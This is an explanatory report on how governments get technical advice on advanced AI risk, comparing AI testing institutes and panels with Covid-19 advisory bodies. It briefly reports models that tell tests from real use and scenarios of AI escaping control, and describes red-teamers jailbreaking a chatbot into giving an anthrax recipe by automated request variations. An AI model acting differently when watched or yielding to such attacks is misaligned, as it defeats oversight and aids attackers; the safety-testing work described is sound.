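# How governments should take technical advice on advanced AI risk

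## Who gives governments technical advice on advanced AI risk?

Governments get technical advice on advanced AI from official testing institutes, panels of outside scientists, international reviews of research and the companies that build the systems. Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. It is built on a model, a program that a developer produces by training on very large amounts of data. Companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

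Most of the advice concerns misuse, loss of control and large accidents. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by attacking a computer network or making a biological weapon. In loss of control, a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. In a large accident, a system that is neither misused nor out of control fails at work many people depend on, such as balancing a power grid. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions and adds a group of systemic risks, such as harm to the labour market.

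They also say ministers face an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the data that would help is privately held, that developers guard it from their competitors, and that nobody collects it systematically.

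### Advisers, decision-makers and four kinds of source

An adviser gives a government findings, or sets out options and their likely consequences. A decision-maker, such as a minister or a president, chooses among the options and answers to the public for the choice. For example, a testing institute gives advice when it reports that a new model gives a novice real help with a chemical weapon. The minister then decides whether to restrict the model. Measurements can't settle that decision, because it also involves judging how much to burden the firms and hospitals that want to use the model.

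Governments can get advice from four kinds of source, which differ mainly in where their evidence comes from and how fast they can advise. One is the standing adviser, a person or council that a government keeps for whatever question comes up, such as the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Standing advisers know how government works and can answer at short notice, but they usually depend on evidence that others have gathered.

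Some advisory groups meet only for a particular emergency. The UK government activates its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for events such as swine flu in 2009 or the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and the participants vary with the problem. Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Subgroups on subjects such as epidemic modelling and human behaviour sent papers to the main meeting. The meeting's conclusions went as advice to ministers, who decided on lockdowns. Many of the participants were academics who were not paid for this work.

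A testing institute produces new evidence by running experiments on AI models, ideally before their public release. For an international assessment, experts instead review existing research, judge its quality and summarise it for many governments at once. This gives them a broad view of the research but little access to information that companies keep private. The 2024 interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* relied only on published sources, and Pouget and colleagues note that it had no mechanism for including classified or proprietary data.

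As of late 2026, six bodies give governments most of their official technical advice on AI. They are two testing institutes, two international assessments and two standing panels. None is an emergency advisory group like the UK's SAGE.

### The testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the largest government efforts of its kind. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than an outside panel, but it can address the prime minister directly. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, did so in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Downing Street published on 30 November. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a financial year and its technical staff at more than 100. It also has priority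 use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion and is distributing more than £15 million in research grants.

A New York Times article, which The Star ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes the testing. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of variations on the request, until it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Other staff measure what models can do rather than how well their safeguards hold. They set models a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much more quickly.

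Developers let AISI test models before release. When Anthropic held back its model Mythos in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws across global networks, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Few advisory bodies in any field work that fast. But AISI has no regulatory power, so its access depends on the developers' consent, and its researchers do not learn how the developers train their models, which limits what its tests can establish. Failing to get a model to do something dangerous shows much less than succeeding would, especially since, as Bengio and colleagues report, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

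AISI publishes research papers and a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and provides free software called Inspect that other researchers can use to run tests. It also shares findings privately with security agencies and with developers, who use them to fix weaknesses.

Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST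 has since also served as acting director.

CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The first, in August 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and the centre later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can test what a model is able to do even where it would normally refuse. They test this because a determined user may later find a way round the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join in,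 and some of the testing can take place in classified settings.

The centre also works on test methods with private firms. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) that should help agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its own test reports, and its officials now report informally to a White House office as well as to Commerce.

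Some American testing takes place outside CAISI. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified assessment of AI models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of these "covered frontier models" to hand them over for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. Because the testing period is tied to a release, a model that a company keeps for its own use may never enter the scheme. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole" and wants the duty of disclosure to cover any sufficiently capable system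 at any stage of development. In August the White House finalised a broader voluntary testing framework, but Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ran on ABC News, puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The fraction is closer to one-ninth at the exchange rate in the New York Times article, which makes AISI's £66 million about $88 million. Ten million dollars would pay about fifty people at £145,000, the top AISI salary for staff below the senior leaders, with nothing left for computing. The gap may grow, because the package that the British chancellor, John Healey, prepared for his autumn budget contains £120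 million for AISI, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026). That is nearly two years' funding at the current rate, but its effect on the annual budget depends on how long the money has to last.

The comparison overstates the difference between the two countries. AISI funds grants and research into remedies as well as tests, while the American total leaves out whatever the National Security Agency and other departments spend on their share of the work. The $10 million measures the capacity of the one American body that the commerce secretary has designated as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

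### Panels and assessments

The European Union keeps its expert panel separate from its testers. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on how to evaluate general-purpose models and can send it a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies give their views in a separate Advisory Forum, which has one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views.

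The panel cannot demand access to a model itself. The Commission has held that power since 2 August 2026, while AISI and CAISI have no legal right of access. The EU unit that does the evaluations has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third as many as AISI's technical staff.

The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has final responsibility for the text. More than 30 people write it, and more than 100 experts contribute in all, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel comments on drafts but cannot veto them. Outside reviewers, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also comment,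 and the writers decide what to accept. The report synthesises research and makes no specific policy recommendations, and its writers do not test unreleased models.

A yearly review like this goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos two months later. A minister who wanted advice on that model needed a testing institute, though the report was useful for background, such as what researchers already knew about AI-assisted hacking.

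The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has a broader mandate, which is to review existing research on the benefits as well as the risks of AI. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 and appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. It publishes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs, which go through less scientific checking, and it launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary of each assessment and a cycle takes six to seven years. The UN Panel's founders chose speed and independence from governments instead. They gave it no body of member states to settle its procedures, and they left the rules for its working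 methods vague. These gaps matter more because four of the 40 experts hold their main posts at large US technology companies.

PCAST, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, is the only one of the six whose members are mostly business leaders. The President appoints the members, who are volunteers from outside the federal government. In March 2026, Donald Trump named the first 13 of a possible 24 members, with his AI adviser David Sacks and his science adviser Michael Kratsios as co-chairs. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist among the 13, the physicist John Martinis. Almost all the rest are current or former chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists and two were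 chief executives.

That membership became more important in October, when the White House set its AI task force to work and gave it 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force commissioned a report from PCAST at its first official meeting. The report is to cover three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". PCAST doesn't test models, so it must rely on what agencies and companies tell it and on what its members know from running companies.

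| Body | Who appoints or runs it | Size or budget | Access to unreleased models | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK science department | £66m a year; 100+ technical staff | Yes, by consent | Tests, research, private findings |
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | $10m a year | Yes, by consent | Tests, benchmarks |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Up to 60 experts | None of its own; the Commission can demand it | Advice and alerts to the AI Office |
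| *International AI Safety Report* | Chair and writers, under a mandate from governments | 100+ experts | No | Yearly review of research |
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | 40 experts | No | Yearly report, thematic briefs |
| PCAST | US President | 13 members named in March 2026; up to 24 allowed | No | Policy advice and reports |

Some of the same people work with several of these bodies. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on AISI's advisory board. AISI staff make up part of the report's secretariat. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU panel, was an informal reviewer of the report. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it helps knowledge spread. But a minister who hears the same conclusion from three bodies should count it as somewhat less than three independent opinions, because it may have come from one circle of people.

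### The informal channel

Developers also advise governments directly, and some of the most consequential advice has come this way. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled them telling him that the systems were improving faster and faster, that this would affect the state, the labour market and the country's security, and that the speed had surprised even them. They spoke candidly about developments that nobody in government could see. But the briefing was private, all three had a large stake in the government's response, and no independent body yet existed that could test their models and give Sunak a second opinion.

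AI developers are also involved in policy work in Washington. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 White House staff and the National Security Council were working towards an agreement on AI and cyber defence, and that the leading developers wanted to help get defensive tools to the people who protect networks. The White House task force plans to consult frontier developers throughout its work. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

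Testimony is the more open form of this advice. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models, and anyone can read the transcript and dispute what he said. When a developer sends legislators the text of a bill, the technical advice is harder to see because it is in the clauses that set out which models the law covers, what counts as a serious incident, and how much proof a regulator needs before it can act. Writing those clauses means answering several contested technical questions, and a legislator without technical staff may not notice that they were contested.

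Ministers who rely on all these sources face four problems. Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and an agreed summary can hide that disagreement from ministers. Few ministers can check a technical argument themselves, so they must often defer to an expert, accepting a judgement because of who holds it, and they need some basis for choosing that expert. Publishing advice lets outsiders find mistakes in it, but publishing details of how to defeat a model's safeguards would also help attackers. The people who know frontier models best tend to have conflicts of interest, such as financial or professional ties that could bias their judgement, but a government that excluded them all would lose much of the knowledge it needs.

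## What did evaluations of pandemic advisory bodies find, and how far do they apply to AI?

Most bodies that advise governments on AI are only a few years old, too young to show how their advice holds up in a long crisis. The Covid-19 pandemic left a much fuller record. From 2020 to 2022, governments closed schools and businesses partly on scientific advice, and inquiries, legislators and academics have since reviewed that advice. These evaluators mostly agree on how the advisory bodies worked but disagree on whether the advice was good. Several of their lessons depend on features of a pandemic that AI risk lacks.

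### Who judged the advisers, and how

The largest evaluation is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, split the work into ten modules, two of which matter here. The *Module 1 report* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024) covers the country's preparations before the pandemic. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), known as Module 2, examines the decisions the UK's four governments took from January 2020 and has a long chapter on scientific advice.

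The Inquiry heard 166 witnesses for Module 2. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* notes that the Inquiry's powers forced the government to disclose WhatsApp messages and private documents that ministers had resisted releasing. No other evaluator has had such a good record of what ministers and advisers told one another. But the findings came more than five years after the first lockdown, and the institute, a think tank, argues that the legal setting made civil servants more wary of openly discussing what had gone wrong.

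Parliament's health and science committees were much quicker, publishing their joint report, the House of Commons' *Coronavirus* (2021), during the pandemic. According to Lancaster University's *Evidence to Science and Technology Committee and Health and Social Care Committee*, they drew on more than 50 witnesses and 400 written submissions, and all 22 MPs, from three parties, agreed the text. One weakness is that Jeremy Hunt, who chaired the health committee, had been health secretary from 2012 to 2018, so he was judging preparations he had partly overseen.

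Sweden's government appointed an inquiry, the Corona Commission, which finished in February 2022. Sweden is a useful contrast because it took its advice mainly from a permanent agency.

Academics have compared more countries in less depth. *The forest or the trees?*, by Bouchat, Blum and colleagues, summarises their 2024 review of research on European advisory bodies. They started with 981 publications and based their findings on 59, most of them qualitative. Those studies mostly covered the UK, Sweden and the first half of 2020, so the review is a weaker guide to other countries and to later advice. The political scientist Roger Pielke has led the EScAPE project, in which more than a hundred researchers evaluated science advice in almost 20 countries. In *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, Pielke wrote that the project's first reports showed uneven performance and no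 shared idea of what "science advice" was supposed to be.

The evaluators could not test experimentally how a different committee would have done in 2020, so they had to judge the advice from documents, testimony given in hindsight, and comparisons between countries that differed in many other ways.

### SAGE's record and its recruitment

SAGE held its first meeting on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020. By February 2022 it had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed to its work. Governments had previously used it for short emergencies, and Hallett found that it was not designed for a job this long or broad.

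SAGE's two chairs, Vallance and Whitty, picked the first participants in consultation with the secretariat. They looked for people with relevant experience, such as scientists who had modelled epidemics during the Ebola outbreak. This was fast, but Vallance told the Inquiry that it tended to bring in experts who were already "known", which reduced diversity. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science subgroup, said that there was no time or money early on for a systematic search, and that only people who could leave their jobs and families for long periods could contribute much. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought that Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling subgroup and that this made the advice less robust.

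Scotland's own advisory group also grew out of existing networks. It had epidemiologists, virologists and behavioural scientists but no direct expertise in health economics or ethics. The pattern was common in Europe, where Bouchat and colleagues found that advisory bodies began with medical scientists and practitioners and neglected social scientists for at least the first year. In several countries a minister or another senior member of the government appointed the members directly.

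The effect of the narrow recruitment is hard to judge, since most of the evidence is the opinion of people who were there. Social care is the clearest case. The House of Commons committees found that SAGE either had too few people who knew the sector or gave the sector too little weight until it set up a social care working group in May 2020. By then hospitals had sent many patients to care homes without adequate testing. A care specialist on SAGE might not have stopped this, because the government was trying to free hospital beds, but ministers would have had advice about what could happen in the homes.

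Whitty told the Inquiry that including every possible group in a meeting would leave the scientists less chance to challenge one another, which is the main argument against a much wider membership. Hallett accepted this but still wanted a better mix of disciplines and backgrounds. Her suggestion does not require bigger meetings, because SAGE changed its participants as the questions changed and could have drawn them from a wider pool.

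The advisers complained most about hearing nothing back. James Rubin, who co-chaired the behavioural subgroup with Yardley, said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Yardley said that working out which decisions it had affected was almost entirely guesswork. The lack of feedback was partly deliberate. Vallance and Whitty took advice to ministers and did not report the private discussions back, which protected the scientists from political pressure. But it also meant that the scientists could not tell which of their papers had been useful, or whether ministers had misunderstood them.

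### Groupthink or good advice?

Evaluators disagree most sharply about groupthink, a group's failure to question the assumptions its members share. In early March 2020 the UK was trying to slow the virus rather than stop it. The House of Commons committees called this approach "fatalistic". They noted that official advisers had proposed it and ministers had accepted it, without either seriously considering what Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea were doing. The committees saw "a degree of groupthink" in that agreement, and ranked the early lockdown decisions and the advice behind them among the worst public health failures in the country's history.

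The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found groupthink, but in the years before the pandemic. Officials, experts and ministers had come to believe that the UK was well prepared and that a plan for influenza would work for any pandemic. They had given little thought to whether measures such as lockdowns would work. Outside praise may have encouraged them, since in 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of preparedness, placed the UK second overall and first for its ability to respond rapidly to an epidemic. Yet Public Health England, the agency responsible, had planned only for outbreaks of a few hundred cases. Ten witnesses, including Whitty and the former prime minister David Cameron, put at least some of the blame on groupthink, while two rejected the idea. The Inquiry concluded that the problem affected the whole system, not just the expert groups.

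In Module 2, Hallett wrote that SAGE had provided "high-quality scientific advice throughout the Covid-19 pandemic" and needed no fundamental change. She did find weaknesses in recruitment, attendance, how government asked for advice, how SAGE wrote it up, and the support for participants.

Different dates explain some of this conflict, because Module 1 covers a period before SAGE had met on Covid-19. The MPs and Module 2 both judged the spring of 2020, and their verdicts differ mainly because they were judging different things. Hallett praises SAGE's work over two years without endorsing every piece of its advice. The Institute for Government points out that her report finds scientists, including Vallance, wrong to have advised against an early lockdown. A body can recruit excellent people, work very fast and summarise the evidence fairly, and still get its most important early judgement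 wrong.

On 13 March 2020, for example, the 23 participants in a SAGE meeting agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. The forecast was reasonable, and a second wave did come after the first lockdown ended. The mistake was to treat a second peak as a reason not to suppress the first. As the MPs argued, suppression would have allowed time for vaccines, treatments and a working test system. Better epidemiology alone would not have corrected this mistake, because somebody also had to ask what the extra months would be worth, and few people on SAGE had that job.

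The unanimity is weaker evidence of groupthink than it looks. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on the modelling subgroup, told the Inquiry that SAGE in effect reported the majority view, and that this may have given an impression of groupthink. If so, the scientists may have disagreed more than the minutes show, but ministers who relied on the minutes would not have known that. On this evidence, SAGE was a well-run body that made a serious early error, and its narrow recruitment may have made the error harder to catch.

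### What the 23,000 estimate measures

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that the mandatory lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier, and that modelling shows this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July. That estimate is the most quoted number from Module 2.

Modellers make this kind of estimate by building a mathematical model of how the virus spreads, adjusting it until it reproduces the actual epidemic, and then running it again with an earlier lockdown. One week could matter a great deal because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, for example, a week's delay leaves four times as many people infected when the lockdown starts. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have cut the final death toll by "at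 least a half".

Such an estimate depends on an assumption about behaviour. People were already changing their habits in March 2020, and nobody knows whether they would have obeyed an earlier lockdown as well as the real one. Ferguson told the Inquiry that very few models are designed to predict how behaviour will change. The estimate also covers only the period up to 1 July. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity when the second one arrived, so the saving over the whole pandemic could have been different.

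Even a perfect estimate would not show how many of those deaths were due to the advice, because the model changes only the date of the lockdown and does not include the causes of the delay. The lockdown was late for several reasons. The advisers had proposed a gradual approach. Testing was so limited that until about 13 March nobody realised there were several times more cases than they had thought. Many people believed that the public would not put up with a long lockdown. John Edmunds, one of SAGE's modellers, said his group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether ministers would accept them.

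It is also hard to assign responsibility for the week in question. It begins on 16 March, when SAGE advised the government to bring in further social distancing as soon as possible. Ministers announced voluntary restrictions that day and made them compulsory a week later. Critics could blame the whole week on ministers for not going further at once, or on SAGE for not giving the same advice on 9 March.

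Settling this would require knowing how ministers would have responded to earlier advice, and they did not always follow the advice they received. In autumn 2020 they declined to order the short "circuit breaker" lockdown that their official advisers recommended. The 23,000 figure is therefore good evidence that delay was harmful in a fast-growing epidemic, but it doesn't show how much harm a better advisory body would have prevented.

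### Do governments create advisory bodies to take the blame?

Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2023), in *Bespoke scapegoats*, asked why so many governments set up new expert groups in 2020 when they already had public health agencies. They start from an old finding in political science that voters notice losses more than gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit. In a long national crisis, a government can't easily pass the blame to local authorities, because people expect it to act. It could blame experts instead, but they may limit what it can do, and they may answer back.

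According to Koppl and colleagues, an ad hoc body, one set up for the occasion, avoids both difficulties. The government chooses the members and the questions, and it can close the body if it becomes troublesome. The experts' standing makes an unpopular policy look unavoidable, and the public can easily see whom to blame if it fails.

The six countries examined were Italy, Poland, Sweden, Uganda, the UK and the US. The strongest example is Poland, where 13 of the 17 members of the Medical Council resigned in January 2022, protesting that the government was ignoring their recommendations. A week later the prime minister abolished the council and created a new one with 29 members.

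The paper calls Sweden its deviant case because the government set up no special advisory body and left most of the work to the Public Health Agency and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. It attributes this to the weakness of the governing coalition, which depended on a 73-point agreement with two smaller parties that wanted business-friendly policies. A narrow panel could have broken the coalition, and a broad one might have given advice the government couldn't control.

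The theory fits some of the facts, but the six cases do not establish it. Sweden is the biggest problem, because Koppl and colleagues also say that its permanent Public Health Agency gave the government a convenient scapegoat if its policy failed. If a permanent agency can take the blame just as well, a wish to shift blame can't explain why other governments created new bodies. The evidence from Poland is also mixed, because thirteen advisers resigned in protest, while the theory says that experts on an ad hoc body are less likely to challenge the government.

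Several of the other bodies would have been unlikely scapegoats. The Trump administration's task force consisted of White House and government agency officials, and the vice-president chaired it for most of its existence. Uganda's prime minister chaired that country's national task force. Voters could hardly have blamed either body without blaming the government.

SAGE fits Koppl and colleagues' argument only loosely. They count it as ad hoc because its membership is not fixed, but the UK had used SAGE since 2009, and Hallett found that its chairs and secretariat, rather than ministers, chose the first scientists. Koppl and colleagues also read its narrow membership as a sign of political control, but Yardley's account that there was no time to search for members explains it at least as well.

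Another, simpler explanation for many of the new bodies is that some countries lacked strong advisory systems. Bouchat and colleagues found that countries with strong advisory traditions, such as the Netherlands, tended to use existing bodies, while countries with weaker systems mostly relied on new ones. This explanation doesn't fit every country either. France had a well-established system but still relied heavily on new groups. Germany relied on its public health institute, but *There Is No One Truth*, by Braun, Sell and colleagues, describes ad hoc committees among the country's sources of expert advice.

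Koppl and colleagues have since changed their emphasis. *Bespoke science* (2025), the version published in *Public Choice*, argues that governments formed ad hoc committees because such committees are easier to control, and its abstract does not mention blame. This claim is easier to defend because outsiders can check whether ministers narrowed a committee's membership or questions, whatever their motive.

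Advisers in Britain did get blamed, whether or not anybody planned it. In autumn 2020, ministers used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown to the public. When the worst case did not happen, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers as if they had predicted it.

Koppl and colleagues concluded in 2023 that governments should rely on their existing bodies, or let the legislature vet the members of new ones. Sweden's experience suggests that governments shouldn't expect too much from existing bodies. The Corona Commission thought that the country's voluntary approach was broadly right, but that the government should have taken stronger measures earlier and had relied too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency. Brusselaers, Steadson and colleagues were harsher in *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*. They noted that Sweden's Covid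 death rate in 2020 was ten times that of neighbouring Norway, although a comparison of two countries can't show how much of the gap came from advice. Ministers may find a permanent body harder to control, but they may also find it harder to seek advice elsewhere.

A permanent body can be vulnerable too, as CAISI's changes of name and director show. With AI, government control of advisers is for now a more pressing concern than blame, because there has been no AI catastrophe.

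### The register of experts

To reduce SAGE's reliance on people it already knew, Hallett recommended that the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, keep a register of experts willing to serve in many kinds of emergency. The office would refresh the register regularly by inviting anyone qualified to apply. This would also let SAGE rotate its participants in a long crisis instead of exhausting the first group. Pielke had made a similar proposal in 2023 and added that a panel may need a range of political and policy views as well as disciplines.

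The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March that the office already had a register for SAGE. It promised to improve how it selects experts during 2026, and to reach more disciplines, institutions and backgrounds. It was much more cautious about open applications, calling them a "longer-term ambition" because of the number of people who might apply, the cost of assessing them, and the need for a register short enough to use in a crisis. It also said that officials would still have to find some experts quickly, because no list can cover every emergency.

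These objections are fair against a general open call across every risk, but much weaker against a small call aimed at a known gap, which the government mentions as an option without giving a date. The open call was the part of the recommendation that most directly addressed the problem Vallance had described, because officials who add only people they already know will not find new experts.

Governments could usefully put out a small call now for people who know how to test advanced AI models and don't work for a developer, and keep their names ready. The field is so small that a government that began looking for independent experts on the first day of an AI emergency would probably end up asking the developers.

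### How far does AI resemble a pandemic?

Most advice on AI has to reach ministers who do not think they are in an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, SAGE's first meeting, the first British cases and the World Health Organization's declaration on 11 March 2020 each happened on a known date and gave officials a reason to change how they worked. AI systems improve from one release to the next, and there may be no single release that marks when an emergency group should meet. Some AI emergencies would be obvious, such as an attack that shut down hospital computers across the country, and a government could call a SAGE meeting for that as it would for a flood.

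This makes Module 1 more useful for AI than the better-known Module 2. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that everybody wants scientific advice during an emergency, but "between emergencies you have to kind of elbow your way in". He also thought a scientific committee was unlikely to have studied something as drastic as a lockdown beforehand unless a senior politician had asked. As a result, nobody worked through lockdown, the most important option of 2020, until the virus had arrived. Ministers could avoid repeating this with AI by asking now what they would do, and which legal powers they would need, if a test showed that a model gave real help with a biological weapon or if a developer reported that it could not shut a system down.

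Feedback is slower for the AI risks that matter most than it was for Covid. In March 2020 the government abandoned its strategy within days of seeing new case figures, and a modeller whose forecast was wrong found out within weeks. Tests can quickly show what an AI model can do today, but they can't check a warning that some future system will escape human control, because that system does not exist yet. A few years without such an escape would not settle the question either, because the warning could be wrong or models might not yet be capable enough. So a government that plans to adjust its AI policy as evidence comes in, as governments did with Covid restrictions, may get the decisive evidence too late to use it.

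The science of AI risk is also less mature than epidemiology. Epidemiologists had a tested theory of how infections spread and data from earlier outbreaks. Several university teams could model the same question, and SAGE's modelling subgroup compared and challenged their answers before passing them on. Even so, Edmunds called the models "relatively crude tools", and some of the most important quantities were very uncertain at first. Governments could copy part of this method by having two institutes test the same AI model separately and explain any difference in their results. This would work less well for judging the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no accepted way to turn a test result into a probability of disaster.

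For that reason, the confusion over worst-case scenarios is likely to be worse with AI. A scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, but British ministers confused scenarios with forecasts of what will probably happen, even though the modellers had given them explanatory notes and briefings. Much advice about loss of control consists of scenarios. An adviser who gives one to a minister should state its assumptions on the same page, along with what evidence would make it more or less likely.

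The two cases differ most over data. The House of Commons committees complained that Britain met the pandemic with "virtually no data to analyse", because it had too few tests and its public bodies did not share their data. The government could fix both problems itself, and it eventually built one of the largest testing systems in Europe. It cannot do the same with AI, because the developers hold the records and the testing institutes depend on their consent. The MPs recommended agreed procedures for sharing data between public bodies, which would be useful but would not cover the developers, who have the most important information. For AI, the closer equivalent is the European Commission's legal power to demand access to a model.

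Finally, nobody on SAGE had made the virus or earned money from its spread. The nearest pandemic parallel is disputed. Winsberg (2025) argues in *Bureaucratic Science* that scientists in government dismissed the idea of a laboratory leak too early, partly to protect their public standing, influence and resources. Such motives are hard to prove from outside, whereas AI developers' income openly depends on the systems they are asked to assess. Hallett's favourable verdict on SAGE concerned a group made up largely of academics, many of them unpaid, with no commercial interest in the hazard. It does not support an AI panel that recruits in the same way and ends up consisting largely of developers' staff.

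### Lessons that still hold

The lessons that still apply to AI despite these differences are mostly about how a government organises advice, because they do not depend on how well anyone understands the hazard. They include recruiting experts before a crisis, working through drastic options in advance, and telling advisers what happened to their work. The last of these takes little effort. A testing institute that learns which of its findings changed a decision, and which ones a minister misread, can write a better report next time. Officials could give this feedback in writing after a decision, without letting advisers into the political argument beforehand.

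The case for outside challenge is stronger for AI than it was for Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments regularly use red teams, groups from outside government that look for flaws in its plans and in the advice behind them. (AI companies use the same term for people who try to break a model's safeguards.) In a pandemic, events would eventually have exposed a false assumption, but feedback on AI is slow, so a mistaken belief, whether complacent or alarmist, could last for years. The Inquiry wanted red teams to include some people who know the subject and others who are simply good at testing an argument. This mix would also make the teams easier to staff in AI, where there are few independent experts.

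Governments should also distrust high ratings of their own preparedness. The UK came near the top of the best-known ranking of pandemic preparedness months before it did badly in the COVID-19 pandemic. Similarly, the size of Britain's AI institute does not show that ministers would know how to respond to an alarming result from it. A better check would be an exercise in which officials give ministers a realistic test report on a Friday afternoon and see who has the authority to act on it and what they decide.

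Reviews of advice on AI have to come faster than they did for Covid-19. In summer 2020 the Institute for Government called for a rapid review so that the government could learn from the first wave before the second, but the fullest account of the advice did not appear until November 2025. If a review of AI advice took five years, the models, companies and ministers may all have changed by the time it appeared.

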